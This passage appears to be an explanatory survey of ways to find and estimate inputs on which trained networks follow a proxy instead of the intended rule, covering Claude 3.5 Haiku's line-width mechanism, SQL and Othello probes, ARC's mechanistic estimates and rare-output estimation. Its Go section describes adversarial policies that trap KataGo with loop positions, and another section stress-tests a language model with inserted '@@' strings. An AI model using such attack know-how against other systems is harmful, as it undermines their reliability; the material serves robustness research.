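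A third position is that researchers should measure the whole network instead of studying its detailed mechanisms. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, a 2026 paper, argues that circuits and interpretable features often give poor warnings of failure, and proposes network-wide measurements similar to the biomarkers doctors use to predict disease. The five attention statistics served a similar purpose for the parentheses networks. Such measurements still require testing, and *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry*, a 2025 study of image classifiers, found conventional ones unreliable.

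Both correlations and biomarkers require a collection of comparable networks whose behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is already known. Li and colleagues could train their parentheses networks in about 25 hours of computing time on a high-end processor, but nobody can train hundreds of copies of a leading language model for this purpose. Counterfactual simulation requires only one model, plus a plausible algorithm for the task and familiar prompts with known answers.

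## How can one find the inputs on which a proxy fails?

Li and colleagues could test their parentheses networks on inputs where the proxy and the intended function disagree because they had built the training data around those inputs. Usually nobody knows which inputs these are. An exact formula for the proxy identifies them. For example, Charton's rules imply that a model must get the GCD of 300,003 and 600,003 wrong. For some very small networks, one can calculate from the weights which inputs will fail. In other cases, researchers have worked from a partly understood mechanism, trained the model on small new tasks, checked its internals against written rules, or searched for failures.

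### Text that disturbs a character count

Old emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width. A language model that continues such a document has to predict where each line ends, but its input tokens don't show how many characters they contain. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In their main example, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the last one has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

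The mechanism has four stages:

1. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the number of characters since the last line break. Just after a break, these heads attend to it. As the line grows, their attention spreads to more recent tokens, so the attention left on the break indicates how many tokens the line contains. The heads in effect multiply this number by the average token length, about four characters, and correct for unusually long or short tokens.
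2. A similar process measures the width of earlier lines and stores it at the line breaks.
3. Other heads compare the two numbers. The model represents each count as a point on a curve in a six-dimensional space. These heads rotate the curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes them attend to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full. Several heads with different offsets together give the number of characters remaining.
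4. Later layers compare this number with the length of the likely next word.

Interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional space had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the representation of 42 with the average representation of another count also changed the model's prediction of a line break.

The first stage depends on heads attending to the last line break, so anything else those heads attend to should disturb the count. Gurnee and colleagues searched a wider range of text for such cases and found the string "@@". Git, a program that records changes to code, uses it to mark the start of a changed passage, so counting from the marker can make sense there but not in ordinary prose.

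Inserting "@@" into the aluminum text, while keeping the line the same length, made the heads attend to both the previous line break and the "@@". The model had given the next line break a probability of 0.79, but it no longer predicted it reliably. Of 180 two-character strings tried in the same places, most lowered the probability moderately and usually left the line break as the top prediction. Only a few, mainly strings from code such as ">>", disrupted the prediction substantially. Many of the most disruptive strings also drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break, as expected under the proposed mechanism.

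The error also appeared when the researchers directly asked the model which of two texts was shorter. When one text contained "@@", the model's choice depended on the length of the part after the "@@", as if the text started there.

A random sample of prose would almost never contain this failure, and the researchers found it only because they knew which attention heads to divert. The method can therefore find only failures connected with the parts of the mechanism that someone has studied. Gurnee and colleagues did not study, for example, how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines or how it handles web links in formatted text. A description may also hold only for the range in which researchers measured it. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted a helix to a language model's character counts and obtained an R² of 0.69 for counts from 20 to 150, but 0.18 when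 the range extended to 300.

### Training the model on a small new task

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, propose a test that requires no knowledge of the mechanism. The experimenter instead needs a theory of what the model should have learned, in the form of a function φ that gives the state φ(x) behind each input x. In Othello, x is a list of moves and φ(x) is the resulting board. The test, called an inductive bias probe, works like this when there are finitely many states:

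1. Invent a task by randomly assigning 0 or 1 to each state.
2. Fine-tune the model on a small number of examples of this task.
3. Record its predictions on other inputs.
4. Repeat with many invented tasks.

A model that relies on the state should give two inputs the same answer whenever their states are the same, and should often give different answers when the states differ. If m(x) is the fine-tuned model's prediction, the two measures are

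R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

R-IB and D-IB are both averages over the invented tasks. Vafa and colleagues report them on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Training an Othello transformer on game records left R-IB at about 0.70 and lowered D-IB from 0.84 to 0.62. The trained network was therefore more likely than an untrained one to treat different boards as the same.

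The boards the model confused tended to allow the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned another type of network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. This suggests looking for failures by choosing two boards with the same legal moves but different discs, then fine-tuning the model on a question that depends on the discs, such as which player has more. Vafa and colleagues tried three such questions, and the models with better probe results generally learned them better.

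Their best-known experiment concerns planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the positions of planets in new ones with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After seeing 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly.

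The researchers also fine-tuned the model on 10,000 solar systems and summarised its predictions with symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The search produced a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). It produced Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

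These formulas are easy to over-interpret, because symbolic regression returns a formula even when no good one exists. Three of the five don't include the distance. They take the cosine of a sine or cosine, which always lies between 0.54 and 1, so no force they predict could be even twice as large as another. The formulas probably show that the transformer's predicted forces had little regular relation to mass and distance, and they are poor evidence that it computes these formulas internally.

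The comparison model also had an important advantage. Under Newton's law, a planet's mass cancels out of its acceleration, so a heavy planet and a light one can follow the same orbit. The simulations left out the pull between planets. A planet's pull on its sun would reveal its mass, but the transformer received positions in steps of about 0.014 times the Earth-Sun distance, and Jupiter moves the Sun by only about 0.005 times that distance. Even a model that had learned Newton's law would therefore have struggled to predict the size of the force in a new solar system. It could still have predicted the force's direction and how its strength changes along an orbit, so the missing masses don't explain the poor results for our own solar system.

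*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues set up the training. Their model treated each small range of coordinates as a separate token, so two neighbouring positions could have very different representations. Predicting coordinates as continuous numbers fixes this. The paper also finds that how much of the past a transformer can use determines which model of planetary motion it learns. With suitable changes of this kind, a transformer learned a Newtonian model.

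Another objection, made in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, is to calling transformers like this one "foundation models", a term that normally means large models with many uses. Vafa's claim in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* is limited to whether models have so far moved from prediction to world models, not whether they can.

The experiment doesn't show that the original transformer used a proxy for predicting positions. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law give the same orbits when planets don't affect each other, so the disagreement set for that task may be empty. The failures appeared only when the researchers asked for something other than positions. Fine-tuning also changes the network, and a poor result may mean that fine-tuning failed to use information the network already had. For example, probes could read the board from Othello-GPT, but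 that doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning on a new task would use the board.

### Testing written rules on a database model

*Beyond Accuracy* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) starts from conditions that any correct method should meet and tests whether the network's internals meet them. The network's task is to turn English requests into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. One request is "Pull up url from safekeeping copy". The database's schema, which lists its tables and columns, has a table called `backup` with a column called `website`, so the correct query is `SELECT website FROM backup`. Because the request uses synonyms, a model must consult the schema to be sure of the names.

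The researchers trained one copy of a small language model on prompts with schemas and another on prompts without them, then tested each copy on both kinds of prompt.

| Schema in training | Schema in test | Names correct | Whole query correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 93.5% | 72.1% |
| No | Yes | 83.6% | 10.4% |
| Yes | No | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| Yes | Yes | 99.1% | 94.0% |

The copy trained without schemas presumably got 94% of the names right by learning which column name usually goes with each word in a request. If so, its disagreement set contains requests to databases that use a different name, such as a column called link instead of website.

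For the internal test, Habibi and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one word of the schema. Let d be the logit of the original name minus the logit of its replacement. The effect of changing the word is

Δ = d(original prompt) − d(altered prompt)

A pair passes if it meets three conditions:

- The size of Δ, ignoring its sign, is at least 0.4.
- Copying the activation at the changed word from the original run into the altered run, in a single layer, undoes at least 90% of the effect.
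- The layer that works for the most pairs also works for this one.

The copy trained with schemas passed on 76% of pairs and the other copy on 59%. The second rate is surprisingly high for a model that never had a schema in training, probably because the conditions mostly test whether the model reacts to a changed word. A Δ of 0.4 multiplies the odds between the two names by only 1.5. A language model may favour a word simply because it has just appeared in the prompt, without using the schema as a schema. The first condition also doesn't depend on the sign of Δ, so a model can pass even if the change shifts its preference in the wrong direction.

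The other two conditions add little. The two prompts differ in a single word, so every difference between the runs begins at that word's position. Restoring the original activation at that position in an early enough layer almost recreates the original run, whatever the model does with the word later. Early layers are therefore also likely to work for most pairs. In the copy trained with schemas, the first three layers accounted for 89% of the passing pairs.

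The results for different kinds of replacement support this explanation. When the new word was unrelated to the old one, the copy trained without schemas passed on 45 of 60 pairs and the other copy passed on 49. When the new word was related, such as "cost" for "price", the copy trained without schemas passed on 14 of 40 pairs and the other copy passed on 27. Most of the difference between the two copies therefore came from related words, which probably change the activations less.

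The share of completely correct queries differs more between the models (22 percentage points) than the pass rate on Habibi and colleagues' test does (17 points). They argue that their test separates the models better than accuracy does, but they base this on accuracy on names, which differs by about five points. A simpler test is to give a model the same request with two schemas that use different column names. A model that ignores the schema can get at most one of them right, and the test doesn't require access to the model's activations.

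This approach requires a task with a known correct method, and Habibi and colleagues don't propose it for open-ended writing. It can also miss a model that uses the schema incorrectly. For instance, a model that always copied the first column name would react to a change in that name and could pass all three conditions. The researchers acknowledge that the thresholds need calibrating on models whose mechanisms are known. Testing the language model before its SQL training would be a useful start, because a pass rate near 59% would mean the conditions measure little besides sensitivity to words. Habibi and colleagues also don't report whether the model writes wrong queries for the pairs that fail, so the test doesn't yet locate the disagreement set.

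### Searching for failures in Go

One can search for failures without a theory of the model if failures can be recognised automatically. This is possible in games because the rules determine who has lost. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A group with no liberties is captured. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program when the attacks on it began, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in visits per move.

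Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The opponent could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It first learned to make KataGo pass too early and lose. After the researchers blocked this with a simple rule, a new opponent learned a different attack. It let KataGo build a large group of stones in a closed loop, then slowly surrounded and captured the group. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture.

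This opponent won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million. KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, but the opponent that beats it loses to human amateurs. Training the opponent took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the opponent's games and, without a computer's help, won over 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot.

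Large loops of this kind are very rare in normal play, so an ordinary sample of games would contain few such failures. The opponent steers each game towards such a loop, so its win rate measures how reliably someone can exploit the weakness, not how often KataGo makes this mistake in ordinary games.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with these loops. The original attack soon stopped working against KataGo with search, but Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further and it started winning again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, a transformer replaced KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only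 between nearby points.

| Defence | Visits per move | Win rate of a new loop attack |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from loop positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice from loop positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from loop positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The new attacks varied the size and position of the loops. People handle these variations about equally well, but a program that had learned to defend against one was often still vulnerable to the next. Defending against any fixed attack took fairly little compute, so Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

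The starting point of a search also affects what it finds. When Tseng and colleagues began from an earlier version of the opponent, training produced an attack that didn't use loops. It led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating a board prevented KataGo from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits. A search that keeps finding loops can therefore miss an unrelated weakness, and a failed search doesn't show that no weaknesses remain.

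### Has anyone found the cause inside the Go networks?

Wang and colleagues report a hypothesis from David Wu, KataGo's creator, that the network may judge whether a group is safe by passing partial counts of its liberties along the connected stones and adding them up. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a loop the counts can return to where they started and be added again. The network might then count six or nine liberties for a group that has three, and treat the group as safe when it is about to be captured.

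The best evidence that loops matter comes from pairs of almost identical positions. Changing the colour of one stone can break a loop without changing the best moves or the safety of any group, yet many versions of KataGo evaluate the two positions very differently. This shows that the loop affects the evaluation, but it does not show that the network counts liberties twice.

Wang and colleagues then compared activations in such pairs. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels (grids with one value for each point on the board) differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels differed between the original KataGo and a version trained on loop positions. Moving a stone had no such effect when the loop was already broken in both positions, so these channels seem to respond to loops rather than to any small change.

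However, the original and retrained networks already differed noticeably from around layer 21, and the researchers say the channels in layer 26 may not be the root cause. They suggest intervening on these channels but report no patching or ablation, so the evidence is only correlational.

The transformer's failure is also evidence against the explanation that the weakness comes from a convolutional network's reliance on nearby points. A transformer can exchange information between distant points in one layer, although it could still learn to count liberties in a similar way. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because an opponent with the same weakness is unlikely to exploit it. That could explain why training never corrected the mistake, but not how the network makes it.

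So neither study identifies the internal cause. One useful experiment would be to copy the channels' activations from a position with a broken loop into the matching position with an intact one. If KataGo then evaluated the group correctly, the channels would be part of the mechanism behind the mistake. Repeating this in earlier layers could help find where the mistake begins.

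## Can one calculate how often a model errs from its weights?

A search that finds no more failures doesn't show how many remain. Researchers could calculate how often the network errs from an explanation of its mechanism, if the explanation were detailed enough. They could then check the calculated error rate against the network's measured accuracy, which is a stricter test than whether the explanation sounds right. "The network attends to the largest number and copies it" sounds equally plausible for a network that is 99.9% accurate and for one that is 90% accurate. To derive the right rate, researchers have to account for every part of the network that can change an answer, including parts that make only a few answers wrong.

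Charton's rules for greatest common divisors passed a version of this test, since they predicted the network's score almost exactly. But Charton inferred them from the network's answers, while the methods below start from the weights.

### Proving that a network is accurate

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLPs. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of all possible input sequences.

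The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so 50 gets over 200,000 times as much as 40. Errors might occur when other numbers are close to the largest. In the sequence 50, 49, 49, 49, for example, the 50 gets only about 53% of the attention. Copying is also unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only 1 in 7,000 random sequences consists entirely of such numbers.

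A proof in this setting combines a program that calculates a number from a network's weights with a mathematical argument that, for any network with this design, the number never exceeds that network's accuracy. The simplest program runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million, and counts the right answers. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy but no insight, and it quickly becomes impossible as sequences get longer.

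The cubic proof uses the mechanism to check fewer cases. For the sequence 5, 20, 9, 12, it checks simpler sequences with the same largest number (20), the same last number (12), and at most one of the others. If the network is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original. If it fails on any of them, the proof counts the original as an error, even though the network may get it right.

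Even shorter proofs examine parts of the network separately and assume the worst case for each. This can lose a lot of accuracy. Suppose one part adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but adding the two worst cases gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss of accuracy with a "mean+diff trick", which moves the average effect of one part into the other before taking the worst cases.

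| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, but its upper limit on P(D), the probability of an error on a familiar input, averages 4.7% over the 151 networks. The true average is 0.08%. Testing 300 random sequences and finding no errors would give a tighter limit of 1%, but only with 95% confidence.

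Better explanations tended to give tighter bounds. Some of the shorter proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of the number attended to. Among proofs of the same kind, networks that fitted this description more closely tended to have tighter bounds. The relationship was moderate, and closeness of fit accounted for only 41% of the variation even in the clearest case.

### Small errors with no pattern

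The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. A short proof replaces parts of the network with simpler versions, and each replacement leaves a small remainder that looks like noise. These remainders mostly cancel in the real network, but a proof can't assume that, so it has to cover the case where they all push the answer the wrong way.

The worst-case error can be far larger than the actual one. Suppose 10,000 remainders each change a score by 0.001, up or down. If the directions are random, the total is typically about 0.1, because the sum of random changes grows with the square root of their number. In the worst case, where all the changes go in the same direction, the total is 10. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that determine attention, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made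 the guarantee worthless. They suspect that many networks have no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't accumulate.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this work, concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares the problem to estimating how many digits of π are zeros. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are, but that is the obvious estimate if the digits have no hidden pattern. Similarly, a heuristic explanation of a network uses the structure that someone has pointed out, assumes there is no more, and gives a best guess that later discoveries can overturn.

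ARC produced a heuristic explanation for the largest-number networks by following the cubic proof but estimating the error terms instead of bounding them. The resulting estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds, but it is not guaranteed to be correct. If a proxy depends on a pattern that nobody has noticed, a proof still gives a valid upper limit on P(D), while a heuristic explanation may give the wrong answer.

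### Mechanistic estimates

ARC now calls such a figure a mechanistic estimate, meaning one deduced from the structure of the network. Sampling instead generalises from individual examples. A mechanistic estimate can be very crude. For a network that chooses among ten answers, 10% is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy before any analysis.

An estimate that uses only the weights isn't necessarily mechanistic. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) cites research by Unterthiner and colleagues in which simple statistics of each layer's weights predicted the accuracy of trained networks without running them. Such a predictor learns a correlation from networks whose accuracy is already known, so it has the same weakness as the forecasts from attention heads when the training settings change.

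One way to judge a mechanistic estimate is to compare its average squared error with that of sampling, using the same amount of compute for both. Sampling is hard to beat because, for a network that is 95.3% accurate, 10,000 random inputs give an estimate that is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well, given suitable advice about the network, and calls this the matching sampling principle. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC describes how outperforming sampling became its main research goal in 2025.

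### Surprise accounting

ARC's other measure asks how surprising the network's behaviour still is once someone has explained it. The surprise of an event with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The total is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the facts that one had to check for the explanation and that could easily have turned out differently. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour remains given those facts.

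ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight yes-or-no inputs that looks random but always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs seems to have an even chance of giving FALSE, so accounting for all the outputs takes 256 bits. Someone then notices that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. Stating this takes one bit and reduces the 256 bits to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106. Closer inspection shows that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half.

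| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND is also paired with an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

A statement combined with its negation by OR is always true, so the last explanation involves no coincidence. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Training a network to do something unlikely requires selection, and an explanation shouldn't need more coincidence than that selection can account for.

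This gives a reason to prefer one explanation to another when many fit, as they did in Méloux and colleagues' tiny networks. But the number of bits depends on which alternatives one considers. Noticing the OR gate takes one bit only if AND and OR were the only options and were equally likely.

### A ten-parameter network and its disagreement set

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters for testing these ideas. ARC has spent the most time on the recurrent networks, which read a list one number at a time and update a few neurons after each. They must find the position of the second-largest number, and the test inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

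The smallest network ARC analysed has two neurons, ten parameters and a list of two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest number is just the smaller one. ARC also built a perfect version by hand, which makes the method easy to follow. Let ReLU(z) be z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. After the first number, the neurons hold

ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀)

The difference between these is x₀. The network can therefore subtract x₀ from x₁ at the next step, and the neurons then hold

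ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

Only one of them is above zero, and it shows which number is smaller.

The trained network does nearly the same thing with slightly wrong weights. Let Δ be its score for position 1 minus its score for position 0. It should choose position 1, making Δ positive, exactly when x₀ is larger than x₁. Because the neurons only add, multiply by constants and replace negative values with zero, Δ is piecewise linear:

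Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

Both coefficients are positive, but their values differ between six regions of the plane, which meet at the origin like slices of a pie. Four of the regions lie entirely on one side of the line x₀ = x₁, and ARC's analysis shows that the network is always right there. The other two contain the line, one where both numbers are positive and one where both are negative. In these regions, the network changes its answer where

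x₁ = (a₀/a₁)x₀

The correct boundary is x₁ = x₀. Training made a₀ and a₁ equal only to within about 1 part in 2,048, so a thin wedge separates the model's boundary from the correct one. The disagreement set D is this wedge and its counterpart on the other side of the origin.

For example, suppose a₀ and a₁ are positive and a₀/a₁ is 1 + 1/2,048, or about 1.00049. The network then gets the pair (1, 1.0002) wrong, because 1.0002 is between 1 and 1.00049. It also gets (1,000, 1,000.2) wrong, since only the ratio matters, but it gets (1, 1.001) right.

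The error rate follows from the angle of the wedge. Near a slope of 1, changing the slope by 1/2,048 turns a line by half that amount, or 1/4,096 of a radian. The two wedges together cover 1/2,048 of a radian. A pair of independent normal numbers is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so

P(D) ≈ (1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

The measured error rate is very close to the calculated one. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs to be as accurate, while the calculation took a handful of operations. The network clearly computes a proxy, "is x₁ less than 1.0005 times x₀?" or something similar, and one can plot the inputs where its answer differs from the answer to the intended question.

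ARC counts about 40 bits of surprise in the explanation. Of these, 14 come from checking the signs of the ten parameters and the sizes of four of them, 4 from comparing the coefficients in the four safe regions, and 22 from finding that the coefficients are almost equal in the other two regions. The 4 bits for the safe regions seem unnecessary because, by the formulas, the ratio a₀/a₁ in each safe region equals one of the four sizes already checked, so 36 bits should be enough. Either total plausibly matches the amount of selection in training, and ARC considers the network fully understood.

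### Why the method stalls at 432 parameters

The next network has four neurons and 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input, and is 98.5% accurate. Checking its regions one by one would already take too many separate facts to count as a good explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries to treat similar regions together. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, and built a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

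With 16 neurons and lists of ten numbers, the network has 432 parameters and is 95.3% accurate. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, which rules out going through them. ARC looked for meaningful quantities in the neurons instead, and found several running maximums. After t numbers, one neuron holds approximately

max(0, x₀, …, xₜ₋₂)

which is the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent one. Another holds the amount by which the most recent number raised the maximum. Three more hold maximums that leave out a different recent number or none, minus the most recent number.

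A sensible way to find the second-largest number in a list is to leave out each number in turn, find the maximum of the rest, and take the smallest of these maximums. In the list 3, 8, 5, leaving out 8 gives a maximum of 5, while leaving out 3 or 5 gives 8, so the second-largest number is 5. ARC used this idea to build a network with 22 neurons that is 99% accurate.

This explanation of five neurons is convincing, but it doesn't yield an error rate. Most of the other 11 neurons are densely connected, and ARC hasn't matched them to neurons in the hand-built network. The formulas for the five are also approximate, and the approximation errors matter more for the more complicated neurons. These errors are probably important for explaining the 4.7% of lists that the network gets wrong. ARC says that matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough, and has made doing so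 a public challenge. Because one estimate could be right by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error of the estimates over many noisy copies.

Martin Keane took up the challenge on the forum LessWrong. Setting every number except the largest two to zero raised the network's accuracy to 100%, so the errors seem to come from interference by the other eight. Almost every ablation reduced accuracy sharply, which suggests the network uses nearly all its neurons. It also seems to represent its answer differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second largest.

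Keane found that the network is much easier to analyse once one knows which neurons are above zero at each step, because each remaining step is then linear. The same property made the ten-parameter network tractable. Keane described the account as long and partly hand-waving, and was still trying to turn it into an estimate of accuracy. For D, the interference is the useful lead. Comparing lists that have the same two largest numbers in the same places but different smaller numbers should show which combinations cause the errors.

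### Estimating the probability of a rare output

One can also estimate how often a network gives a particular output without explaining the whole network. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the problem as finding

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], for x drawn from a known distribution

where M is the model and C is a precise test of its output. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight simple input distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters. The event was that a chosen token became the model's top prediction. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, but the events had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, so ordinary sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero. The researchers obtained the true values from about four billion samples.

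Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, q, in which the event is more common, and corrects for the change. Each input that produces the event counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, where p is the original distribution. Suppose only one input causes the event, and its probability is 1 in a million under p and 1 in 100 under q. A sample of 1,000 inputs from q should include it about ten times. Each occurrence counts as 0.0001, so ten occurrences give an estimate of 10 × 0.0001/1,000, which is the correct 1 in a million.

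Activation extrapolation can estimate how often a model produces a rare output without finding an input that causes it. Wu and Hilton's best version splits each of n observed activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into n², or about 4.3 billion, artificial ones. The method then counts how many of these would produce the rare output. It assumes the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

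Importance sampling and extrapolation both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling generally did best. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that causes the event. People normally can't find such an input when a proxy is well hidden.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) confirmed both weaknesses. Importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest events and returned zero, while extrapolation tended to overestimate their probability. Parulekar and Liu instead estimate the probability in stages. Their method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the output, generates new ones near them, and repeats with a higher threshold. A probability of 1 in a million then becomes the product of six probabilities of about 1 in 10, each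 of which is easy to estimate.

Which method is better depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

On this scale, the penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. Because this scoring favors methods that tend to overestimate, extrapolation could beat the staged method. When the two penalties were about equal, the staged method won on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the other model. Someone checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the estimate that errs high.

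The event in these experiments depends only on the model's output, but whether an input belongs to D also depends on the right answer. Measuring P(D) this way therefore requires a formula for f as well as one for the input distribution.

### Estimates without running the network

In May 2026, ARC researchers beat sampling at estimating the average output of one class of networks, without running them on any input. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) considers MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The method starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. For instance, if a neuron's input is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399.

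A full description of thousands of interacting neurons would be too large, so the method tracks summaries called cumulants. The first cumulants are the neurons' averages, the second are their variances and covariances, and higher ones measure departures from a normal distribution. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently high precision, the best version of the method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width.

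The advantage was especially large for rare events. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the researchers estimated how often a value in the last hidden layer exceeded 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, the typical error was under 30% for probabilities near 1 in 570,000. Sampling with that much computation would almost always give an estimate of zero.

The method works less well on deeper networks. It beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four, but its most detailed version did worse than sampling with eight. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd then ran a contest to improve on it. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best entries for networks 32 layers deep tended to be variations on sampling. For the second phase, which closed on 17 October 2026, the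 organisers tried to give cumulant methods a better chance by making the networks wider and only 16 layers deep.

A bigger limitation for studying proxies is that a random network hasn't learned anything. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction, with training as the harder second step. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the method would need a way to identify which ones to track. ARC hopes to update this information after each training step. The method also needs a formula for the input distribution. Wu and colleagues say that handling distributions known only through examples, such as ordinary text, is an open problem.

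### When the inputs change

An error rate calculated for familiar inputs may be a poor estimate of the rate for other inputs. Given two positive numbers, the ten-parameter network with a₀/a₁ equal to 1 + 1/2,048 is wrong 2.4% of the time if x₁/x₀ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.99 and 1.01. If that range is narrowed to between 0.9999 and 1.0001, the network is wrong whenever x₁ is larger, which is 50% of the time. The wedge is the same in both cases, so someone who has derived it can calculate the error rate for any new distribution Q, while someone who has only measured the rate of 1 in 13,000 has to measure again.

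Without a description of D, the rate for familiar inputs gives a limit only if the shift is mild. If no input is more than c times as likely under Q as under the training distribution, then

Q(D) ≤ c × P(D)

For this network and c = 100, the error rate is at most about 0.8%. But Wu and Hilton are concerned about shifts with no such limit, especially when someone searches for inputs that cause a bad output. If Q includes inputs that never occur in training, no finite c exists.

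*Low probability estimation*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a model that works out the current year from dates in its input. Such a model could follow the intended rule f for every year in its training data and another rule for later years. Even a perfect estimate of its error rate on familiar inputs would then miss the errors on later dates. To count those errors, the researcher has to choose an input distribution that gives later dates at least a small probability.

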